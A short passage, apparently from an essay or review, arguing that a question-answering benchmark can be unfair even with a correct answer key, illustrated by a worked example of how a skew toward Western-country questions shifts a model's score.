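But a test can be unfair even if every answer in its key is correct. Branford and Kraft cite a study, co-written by Kraft, of 20 question-answering datasets, which found that several contained disproportionately many questions about men or Western places. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions about Western countries and 60 per cent of questions about the rest of the world. It scores 84 per cent on a test where 80 per cent of the questions are about Western countries, and 75 per cent on a test where half are. Correcting every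 error in both answer keys could still leave that nine-point gap, because the gap comes from someone's decision about what to ask.
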